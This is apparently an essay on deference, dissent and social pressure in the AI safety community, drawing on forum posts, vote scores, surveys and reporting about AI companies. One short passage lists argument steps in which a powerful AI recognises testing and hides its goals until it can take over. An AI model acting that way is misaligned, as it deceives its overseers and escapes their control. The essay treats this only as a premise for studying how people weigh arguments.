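Other commenters explained why people keep pretending. One said that finding out exactly why a program crashed takes much longer than having it retry, and employers mostly want the project finished. Another blamed measures of academic productivity, which reward frequent small results. Both pressures resemble what the researcher saw in the fellowships. Nobody in the discussion could say how common the pretence is, but Ada's experience supports Wentworth's point that it hinders learning.

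### Who needs a licence to disagree

Ines may believe that only somebody with a better record is allowed to contradict her supervisor. Yudkowsky (2017) attacked this attitude in *Hero Licensing*, an imaginary conversation set in 2010. His younger self is writing a Harry Potter story that he hopes will teach readers to think rationally. A masked stranger, plainly Yudkowsky from 2014, describes its future success, including more reviews than any of the other 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website. The younger Yudkowsky thinks there was about a 10 per cent chance of doing at least that well. Pat Modesto, a critic, says 0.1 per cent would be extremely generous.

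Pat asks what the average story with a rational character achieves, and warns that being wrong feels just like being right. Yudkowsky answers that people remember this warning only when they already doubt someone. It can be given just as easily to somebody who is right, so it can't help anyone tell good ideas from bad. He suspects that critics like Pat pick whichever comparison predicts failure. The title refers to the licence these critics seem to demand, as though people needed a certain rank before attempting anything remarkable. On this view, many demands for modesty are attempts to stop people from acting above their status.

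The argument also protects some people who disagree with Yudkowsky. If Ines has her own reasons for saying 10 per cent, and a follower of Yudkowsky asks how a first-year could understand AI risk better than someone who has studied it for twenty years, the follower is behaving like Pat. Someone who says that everybody with a low estimate has failed to understand the problem is also behaving like Pat, unless he can say what Ines in particular has missed.

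*Hero Licensing* is more useful to dissenters with their own models than to those who disagree with Yudkowsky because most other experts do. If Ines said that she preferred the 5 per cent median from the survey of researchers, she would be appealing to the outside view, and Yudkowsky's argument would count against her. *Hero Licensing* also doesn't oblige anyone to believe Ines. The younger Yudkowsky admits that being outside the group of average authors doesn't make him better than them, and he claims only the right to try and see what happens. He can find out within a few years whether a story attracts readers, but nobody can test an extinction estimate that way.

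Asking for credentials can also be reasonable. A funder has to ask why an applicant expects to succeed where others failed, because the money could go to somebody else. When Ines's supervisor asks why he should trust her estimate, she can test his motive by citing an experiment as evidence. If he starts asking about the experiment, he was curious, but if he only repeats that she is new, he was probably defending his rank.

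The story's success is weak evidence that Yudkowsky judges his own chances well. If he and a real Pat had written down probabilities of 10 and 0.1 per cent in 2010, the outcome would have favoured him by log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, compared with one bit for the olympiad bet. But the conversation never took place, and he wrote most of it in 2014, when he already knew how the story had done. He also chose a project that worked, and a fair count would include his other projects, such as the programming language Flare.

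### Saying which steps are borrowed

Shlegeris wanted people to be able to act on arguments they hadn't fully checked without having to pretend they had. He described as unhealthy both a culture where people are embarrassed to say they don't follow the arguments for what everyone believes and one where people look foolish for believing something because they trust the person who said it.

He borrowed his solution from Lean, a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. Somebody writing a long proof in Lean can type "sorry" in place of a step she hasn't proved, and the program will accept it for the time being and check the rest. Shlegeris thought people should know where the "sorrys" are in their own beliefs. Ines could have done this with her supervisor's claim:

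1. A powerful AI will have goals its makers didn't intend. (She has studied this.)
2. It will understand when people are testing it. (She read this in a paper.)
3. It will hide its goals until it can take over. (Sorry: her supervisor says so.)
4. No weaker system will try the same thing first and fail visibly. (Sorry: her supervisor says so.)

At the interview, she could have said which steps she had checked and that she trusted the fourth step least. She could also have said what would make her stop relying on her supervisor, as *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends. For example, she might stop relying on him for the fourth step if researchers caught two weaker systems hiding their goals.

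Shlegeris thought people should be free to doubt a step without immediately saying how this changes the conclusion. That makes voice cheaper, because Ines can question step four without telling her supervisor that he is wrong about extinction. But somebody eventually has to work out what the doubt implies. Suppose the supervisor gives each step a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, and Ines persuades him that the last deserves only 50:

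Before: 0.9⁴ = 66%

After: 0.9³ × 0.5 = 36%

If he also has a separate argument for the same conclusion, equally strong and independent of the first, her objection matters less:

Before: 1 − 0.34² = 88%

After: 1 − 0.34 × 0.64 = 78%

Shlegeris believed that real conclusions usually rest on many arguments, so he often changed his mind about one argument while his broader beliefs changed slowly. That is reasonable as long as the broader beliefs do change. If a team accepts doubts about every step but never lowers its estimate, it is being polite about disagreement without taking it into account.

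Shlegeris had written that effective altruists generally have better opinions the longer they have been involved. Ngo said in a comment that this fails wherever the whole movement is wrong, and members won't notice because they share the mistake. He thought it odd to discuss only deference to other effective altruists. Writing down whose word each step relies on would at least show Ines whether every name came from the same small community.

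Savoie's answer to how much people should defer was that it depends on their experience and on the question. Someone who has never looked under the hood of a car should trust a mechanic, but someone who has spent thousands of hours repairing cars may know more about a rare part than the mechanic does. He gave rough examples for effective altruists, using GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities:

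| Experience | Could defer on | Should investigate |
|---|---|---|
| One book and about an hour a week, for less than a year | Which charities are best | Whether GiveWell is the best evaluator |
| Three books and one or two years in a local group | Which neglected causes are worth considering | Which cause to focus on |
| Two years leading a group and one year in a job | What a particular organisation should plan | Their own ethical and epistemic trade-offs |
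| Years of full-time work | Choices between similar charities | The biggest weaknesses of the movement's views |

Even a beginner has something to investigate, so nobody needs seniority to start thinking for herself. Savoie also wanted people to defer less on questions that depend on values or on unclear judgments about evidence. For example, GiveWell's estimates of how many lives a malaria charity saves deserve more deference than its view of how to weigh lives against income. When Nanda decides whom to trust, he similarly asks whether the experts would find out if they were wrong. By both standards, Ines should defer readily to her supervisor about how to run an experiment, but much less about the probability of extinction.

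Stefan Schubert disagreed with Savoie and thought many effective altruists deferred too little. He said critics who have spent less time on a question should suspect that they have missed something. Savoie replied that organisations hire people who already share their outlook, and that outsiders often overestimate how carefully anyone has examined a question. To show that unusual projects can be worth the risk, he cited two organisations that more experienced people had advised against. One was the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed five months later, and a jury convicted its founder of fraud. The example now supports Schubert, though one failure doesn't settle how much people should defer.

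The 2026 post *11 ways to be less deferential* goes further than Savoie in encouraging people who know little to speak. It grew out of a conversation with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and its writer admits to perhaps not being deferential enough. Its first suggestion is to accept being ignorant and have opinions anyway. Nobody can keep up with all the news about AI, and if everyone who realises this keeps quiet, only people who don't realise it will join the discussion. Stating a guess and letting others correct it is often faster than reading everything first, and people who haven't read the usual arguments may think of something new.

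The post recommends starting with broad questions, such as whether people should stop building AI, because beginners can discuss them without much technical knowledge. It also suggests admiring people who ask questions that might be silly, and not saying you understand something until you do. When someone doesn't seem to be making sense, it advises readers to consider that he may not be, before they decide that they themselves are fools. Some of the advice is less practical, such as having parents who teach you that everyone else is an idiot.

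Savoie and the 2026 post conflict less than they seem to, because Savoie mostly discussed decisions about money and careers, while the post is mostly about forming and sharing opinions. Ines can tell her colleagues that she doubts step four and still let more experienced people influence which job she takes. Nanda similarly tries hard to form his own views, then defers a lot when he makes big decisions. He also thinks research assistants, engineers and operations staff can do excellent work without an inside view, and that nobody should look down on them for lacking one.

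One commenter on the post finds low status helpful because people may defer to a high-status person's mistaken opinion, but a low-status person's idea will persuade them only if it is good. This should reassure Ines that she won't mislead her colleagues. But her job is still at risk if her supervisor dislikes hearing a first-year admit ignorance and disagree with him anyway.

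## What happened to people who disagreed in public

Ines could try to judge the risk to her job by looking at people who have disagreed with senior figures in public. Nobody has collected these cases systematically. Most of the well-documented ones are forum posts. Anyone can read the posts' scores and comments, but these rarely show what happened to the writer afterwards.

### Garfinkel's post

Garfinkel was running the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, when he published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, and he had already criticised the classic arguments for AI risk in a set of slides and a podcast interview. Because he wasn't a junior researcher, his experience is a better guide to what Ruth would risk than to what Ines would.

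Garfinkel's post scored 285 points on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where readers vote posts up or down and established users' votes count for more. This was the fourth-highest score of June 2022. The post also drew 194 comments, and no other top post that month had more. "A List of Lethalities" got 162 points and 53 comments on the same forum, though many of its readers probably voted on LessWrong instead.

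June 2022 was also a good time to publish criticism, because the forum had just announced a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Of the three posts that outscored Garfinkel's, one was a list of critiques somebody wanted to read, and another was forecaster Nuño Sempere's critical review of a major funder's spending on criminal justice reform. A post about a famous person's mistakes might do worse when nobody is asking for criticism.

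Ngo said he had downvoted Garfinkel's post. He agreed that a lot of people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he thought the post's claims were too strong and its method was bad. Because deference is so closely tied to status, he feared that readers would take away only "downweight this person". He thought it would have been much more useful and much less controversial to say that people were overreacting to "Death with Dignity", and to explain where Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident and why readers weren't allowing for it.

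This disapproval was fairly easy for Garfinkel to deal with. Ngo gave his reasons, argued about them at length and later developed them into his own post, so Garfinkel knew exactly what the objection was and could answer it.

Another commenter was "a bit confused" that the post didn't break the forum's rules, but had looked for a rule against personal attacks and found none. They said a rephrased version would have been fine, even though they would still have disagreed with it, and that they had loved Christiano's list of disagreements. Someone replied that this was a considerable overstatement, and that it would be bad if the rules prohibited such an article.

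The commenter wanted people to be able to be confidently wrong without readers holding it against everything they said afterwards. Someone who spends years on a speculative idea already loses time and money if it fails, and fewer people will try if they also stand to lose their reputation. The other person answered that banning posts like Garfinkel's would do more harm to the culture, and that criticising a post is very different from prohibiting it. The commenter accepted that the forum's moderators may have made the right call.

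Both of them worried that people would lose status, but they had different people in mind. A public list of somebody's failed predictions makes it easier for others to doubt him. Anyone considering a dramatic forecast also learns from the list that a critic may bring it up twenty years later. Garfinkel's post may therefore have made low estimates less risky to state and high ones riskier.

One reader, new to both effective altruism and AI risk, called the post and its comments "very illuminating". They had wondered why hardly anyone challenged the confident predictions of doom within ten years, and had attributed this to "reverence and fealty" towards Yudkowsky. They hadn't known about his early mistakes, though some older members had for a long time. One commenter had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003 and had thought even then that the idea behind Flare, his team's programming language,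 was ludicrous.

Garfinkel kept hearing that Yudkowsky had an exceptionally good record. He thought this was wrong and wrote some notes about it, but did nothing with them. He decided to publish his criticism after "Death with Dignity", which he thought would be very damaging if many people believed it. He didn't say that fear for his reputation had held him back, and he may have had other work to do. But a count of Yudkowsky's public critics before then would not have included him.

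### Whom a post attacks, and how

A month after Garfinkel's post, Lifland (2022) published *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk*, a list of reasons he was reluctant to believe that AI was both close and very dangerous. He separated the reasons that should affect his estimate from those that shouldn't. Among those that should, he included Yudkowsky's overconfidence about past technology, which might justify giving Yudkowsky's specific assessments slightly less weight. Lifland added little beyond a link to a more comprehensive post and its comments. He could make the point in a few lines because Garfinkel had already made the controversial argument.

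Lifland's post scored 206 points. The score should not be read as a reward for dissent, because after sharing his doubts he agreed with most of his readers, concluding that AI was the biggest known existential risk "by a substantial margin". He was also gentle with Yudkowsky, whom he admired in many ways but found hard to read and sometimes bombastic, and he said that his feelings about Yudkowsky had no bearing on the arguments.

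Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, criticised the argument for AI risk without criticising any particular person. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the argument step by step, then listed the gaps she saw in it. One reason she gave for expecting AI systems to pursue goals was the coherence arguments, which Garfinkel had used as an example of Yudkowsky's overconfidence. Grace's readers can reject that step without judging Yudkowsky, whereas Garfinkel's readers had to decide whether it counted against him.

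Sempere published his own sceptical post about existential risk from AI in January 2023. A comment there linking to Garfinkel's post received 67 points, so people were still using that post seven months later. Like Garfinkel, Sempere was already an established critic. His review of the criminal justice grants had scored 303 points, even though it criticised a funder, now called Coefficient Giving, that is also one of the most important in AI safety.

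In April 2023 Jacob Cannell, a longtime LessWrong contributor, published "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" there. That August a philosophy undergraduate published a post on both forums calling Yudkowsky "frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong". The table compares the scores of these posts, except Grace's and Sempere's, as of 2024 or 2025.

| Writer and date | Writer's position | Subject | EA Forum | LessWrong |
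|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel, June 2022 | head of a research institute | Yudkowsky's forecasting record | 285 | 29, for a link to the post |
| Lifland, July 2022 | forecaster | his own doubts about high risk soon | 206 | |
| Cannell, April 2023 | longtime contributor | Yudkowsky's view of AI doom | | 110 |
| The undergraduate, August 2023 | student | Yudkowsky's reliability | 47 | −32 |

Cannell attacked Yudkowsky by name on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky created, about the subject Yudkowsky cares about most, and still got 110 points. The undergraduate's post, which got −32, was about whether consciousness is physical, how an ideal agent should make decisions, and whether animals are conscious. It didn't dispute catastrophe estimates. The student called AI "a genuine risk" and thought Yudkowsky had probably done more good than harm by warning about it.

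Several LessWrong commenters agreed with the student that Yudkowsky was overconfident, and one said that even people who respect him widely acknowledge it. The commenters mostly objected to how the student had argued. The post opened with a quotation accusing the linguist Noam Chomsky of lying for fun, though the student never accused Yudkowsky of lying. One commenter called the post "mostly wrong and mostly deceptive" and cited this opening. Another suggested a new title that limited the criticism to metaphysics. Some thought the student had misunderstood the decision theory. The student came to think the tone was "not ideal" and rewrote much of the post.

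Yudkowsky replied on the EA Forum and defended his argument about consciousness. He declined to discuss the rest in detail because the post had begun with personal attacks before giving any evidence for them, which was a reasonable complaint. He also wondered whether fake accounts had voted for the post, or whether its popularity showed "a downfall of EA". A public rebuke from somebody that famous could frighten an undergraduate, but it also draws attention to the post.

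This comparison suggests that tone and quality matter more than whether somebody disagrees with Yudkowsky. It can't show how much each matters, because the posts also differ in subject, writer and year. Cannell was an established member of the forum and the undergraduate wasn't, so seniority may explain some of the gap between their scores. Garfinkel's 29 points on LessWrong are hard to interpret because many people who followed the link will have voted on the EA Forum instead.

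### What a score of −32 means

LessWrong limits how often some users with low scores can post, and one commenter thought the undergraduate should be a test case for this policy. The undergraduate's post had drawn a lot of discussion and had a score of −24 from 75 votes at the time, from which the commenter estimated that about 40 to 44 per cent of the votes were positive. The commenter thought a writer with that much support should be able to reply and keep posting.

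The commenter's estimate is about right if each vote counts for two points on average. A score of −24 then means that there were 12 more downvotes than upvotes:

LessWrong: (75 − 12) / 2 = 31.5 upvotes out of 75, or 42%

On the EA Forum, another commenter counted 106 votes and a score of 57, which would mean 28.5 more upvotes than downvotes:

EA Forum: (106 + 28.5) / 2 ≈ 67 upvotes out of 106, or 63%

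One forum seems to have approved of the post and the other to have rejected it, but support differed by only about 21 percentage points, and both forums had large minorities who disagreed. One commenter thought, though they were unsure, that some EA Forum users simply disliked Yudkowsky and enjoyed seeing someone take him down "a peg or two". If so, attacking him may have improved the student's standing with some readers and damaged it with others.

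Scores also leave out personal reactions. One LessWrong reader who had no time to discuss the arguments told the student that their recent posts were of unusually high quality and that it would be a delight to talk over a beer. Ines might value one such message from a potential mentor more than a few dozen points from strangers. She might also lose a job because one person disliked her post but never commented on it.

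Some LessWrong users have said that doubting the danger of AI puts people at a disadvantage on the site. One wrote that people get a lot further there by defending concerns about extinction than by dismissing or ignoring them. Someone replied that nobody would hold it against a user for staying out of those discussions. That may be true, but staying out doesn't help anyone who has evidence against the majority's view. An anonymous user wanted only moderators to see scores and wanted the site to encourage anonymous posting.

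People disagree about how Yudkowsky treats those who disagree with him. One LessWrong user called somebody's apology "an unhealthy obeisance" and accused Yudkowsky of often trying to lower the status of people who disagree with him. A defender said that he usually thinks carefully about how he communicates but sometimes gets triggered and becomes abrasive, and thought this happens to almost everyone who argues online a lot. Neither user measured how often he behaves this way. Even an occasional harsh reply may discourage junior people from disagreeing.

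### The cost of saying the danger is high

People with high estimates have also lost standing for stating them, especially in universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies the inner workings of AI systems, compared the suspicion they faced to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A doctoral student who told her department that AI would probably kill everyone would have had to overcome this suspicion before anyone considered her reasons.

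Some of this suspicion came from Yudkowsky's reputation. In the comments on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Shah recalled hearing several machine-learning researchers say something like "that crazy stuff from Yudkowsky". He worried that some people dismissed AI risk completely because they had come across Yudkowsky and found him off-putting. Garfinkel had warned that people may stop listening to someone who gives an extreme probability without a strong justification, though he didn't want anyone to misrepresent how worried they were. A student who gives an estimate of 40 per cent may therefore be dismissed because someone else said 99 per cent, if her professors don't distinguish between the two views.

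Academic attitudes to AI safety have changed. Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" among students. MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, saw applications rise about twentyfold in three years and is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. This shows that a student can work on safety without embarrassment, but not that she can as easily give a high estimate of the chance of extinction, because studying how AI systems work or fail doesn't require believing that they will probably kill everyone.

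People inside AI companies who want to describe the dangers face a more formal obstacle. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. The employee said this influenced which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on something the company won't let them publish. If a project is never started, there is no rejected paper for outsiders to find.

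A former OpenAI researcher also said there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussing its downsides. This describes a disadvantage to being pessimistic, but the source is unnamed and gave no example of a paper that OpenAI stopped. The researcher asked for anonymity because of concerns about professional retaliation, even after leaving the company. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, gave his name and remembered a more relaxed company. He had felt relatively well insulated from commercial pressure, though he thought this would be harder now.

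The leaders of these companies talk openly about the possibility of catastrophe and say that this is why a careful company should build powerful AI first. Transformer calls this "safety-washing". On this account, a chief executive can make his company look responsible by stating a high probability of disaster, while an employee who publishes evidence that its current model is dangerous may make it look irresponsible, even if her estimate is lower than his. How much status a speaker loses then depends less on the estimate than on whether the statement makes the speaker's employer look bad.

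Lifland described a reason to avoid high estimates that doesn't depend on an employer. He is competitive and likes saying "I told you so", but people who predict doom can only be embarrassed, because if they were right, hardly anyone would be left to hear it. He admitted this had made him more hesitant about high estimates, though he knew it had no bearing on whether they were correct. He also hesitated because he enjoys debating and taking the contrary side. Agreeing that AI was the most important problem felt boring, and he thought it would be more fun to find an unusual opinion and win people over to it.

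The July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" let people speak up together, so an employer who resents their signing has less reason to single out any one of them. The letter supports a policy without stating a probability of catastrophe, so people who put the risk at 5 per cent can sign it alongside people who put it at 95. Signing doesn't reveal how worried they are, and they don't have to defend a number. Ines could sign it without her supervisor learning that they disagree about the risk.

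### Opinions given without a name

Anonymous surveys might show what people think when disagreeing can't hurt their standing. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran an anonymous survey of people working on AI risk. A year later, a commenter on Garfinkel's post cited the results as evidence that Yudkowsky had put the chance of disaster at 96 to 98 per cent. Someone else pointed out that two respondents from MIRI had given answers in that range, and that nobody had identified them.

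The commenter said that one of these respondents, who had answered 98 and 96 per cent to the survey's two questions, had left a remark that sounded like Yudkowsky. The commenter was guessing, and the other person said they didn't know who had written it. But the guess shows a weakness of anonymous surveys in a small field, where people who write distinctively or hold an unusual combination of opinions may still worry that colleagues will recognise them. A junior researcher at a small institute might have this worry, and so moderate her answers or leave the comment box empty.

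Comments in the same discussion suggested that MIRI's staff might be less pessimistic than its reputation implies. The commenter remembered somebody at MIRI once writing that most of its researchers didn't put the chance of doom above 90 per cent. Another reader said there was a lot of internal disagreement below director level. The survey couldn't settle the question because only five people who identified themselves as MIRI researchers had answered it. If two of the five were above 95 per cent, the proportion among all staff could be much higher or lower than 40 per cent, especially if people with strong views were more likely to respond.

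To measure pressure on public statements, a survey would also have to ask what estimate each person gives colleagues, or what she guesses the others think. Suppose ten members of an institute privately have a median estimate of 50 per cent, but each guesses that the others' median is 90. They would all feel more alone than they are, and reading out the private answers at a single meeting could correct this. A survey that collects only private estimates would find the 50 per cent median but miss the mistaken guesses.

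### People who stayed silent

The people who publish their disagreements are probably the ones with the least to fear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people privately disagree with the field's best-known figures. Twenty are senior, with a 5 per cent chance of losing an opportunity if they say so, and eighty are junior, with a 50 per cent chance. Fifteen of the seniors speak up, but only five of the juniors do:

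Harmed among those who spoke: (15 × 5% + 5 × 50%) / 20 = 3.25 / 20, or about 16%

Harmed if everyone had spoken: (20 × 5% + 80 × 50%) / 100 = 41 / 100, or 41%

Someone who studied the twenty public cases would conclude that disagreeing is fairly safe, even though it would be dangerous for most people considering it. The cases in the table have this problem, since Garfinkel and Cannell were not typical of people who doubted Yudkowsky.

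The silent people might also be wrong about the danger. If the juniors' real chance of losing an opportunity were 5 per cent but they believed it was 50, the same five would speak and the other seventy-five would never discover their mistake. Public cases look reassuring whether or not the juniors are right about the danger. People who suffered for speaking may also be more likely to write about it than people who spoke and had nothing happen to them, which would make disagreement look more dangerous than it is.

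The number of public critics also isn't enough to work out how many people disagree silently. Five critical posts would imply ten dissenters if half of those who disagree eventually publish something, but five hundred if only one in a hundred does. Ada, the data scientist who spoke in an "AI safety compatible" mode at meetings, would have counted as a supporter until she described what she had been doing.

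Juniors in AI safety could have reason to be especially careful about disagreeing. Transformer describes a field in which colleagues, friends, partners and funders often work in the same few buildings, mostly in London and around San Francisco. A quarrel about an estimate could therefore affect someone's personal life too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently assessed applicants for his team, said it was much easier to take on somebody he already knew than to vet a stranger. This is a sensible way to save time, but a junior's next job may then depend on what a few people think of her.

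Some of the field's forums also restrict who can post. To join the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's more selective offshoot, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of excellent work on LessWrong. Its moderators say a job in alignment isn't enough. This probably improves the discussion by keeping out bad posts, but it also means that critics need the approval of people they may want to criticise. Competent critics who don't earn that trust won't appear among the forum's dissenters.

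Some people who depend on this network criticise it publicly. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, which it reported had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Transformer still published an article about groupthink among the people Coefficient funds. The article quoted a group of researchers who took the danger of scheming AI seriously but thought a tight-knit community was prone to exaggerate the evidence for it. Established journalists and researchers can apparently make this criticism, but it is harder to know whether a fellow hoping for a grant could.

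James-Hartree called juniors' silence a likely "information bottleneck" when inviting them to take part in a survey, which was meant to find out whether it is a marginal issue or a major obstacle to their organisations' work. Juniors might be hiding disagreements about extinction, or they might mostly be avoiding basic questions because they don't want to waste a senior person's time. These problems would need different remedies. A team could solve the second by setting aside an hour a week for questions, and nobody would have to become more tolerant of unusual estimates.

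The request cited research on other workplaces reporting that new employees start out willing to speak up and learn to stay silent within their first year. If AI safety is similar, Ines is in the year when this happens. Her supervisor could test this by asking each new employee after one month and again after a year, "What did you disagree with this week and not mention?" Someone else would need to collect the answers, or the same reluctance to speak would distort them.

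Even with a good response, the survey's result could be too high or too low, because people who feel they can't speak have more reason to fill it in but may be too afraid to. The Institute for Classical Dialogue, which is behind the project, develops ways to improve discussion in research teams and would have more to offer if the problem turned out to be large. The survey is only for people who currently work at an AI safety organisation, so it won't reach someone junior who stated an unwelcome estimate, lost her job and left the field.
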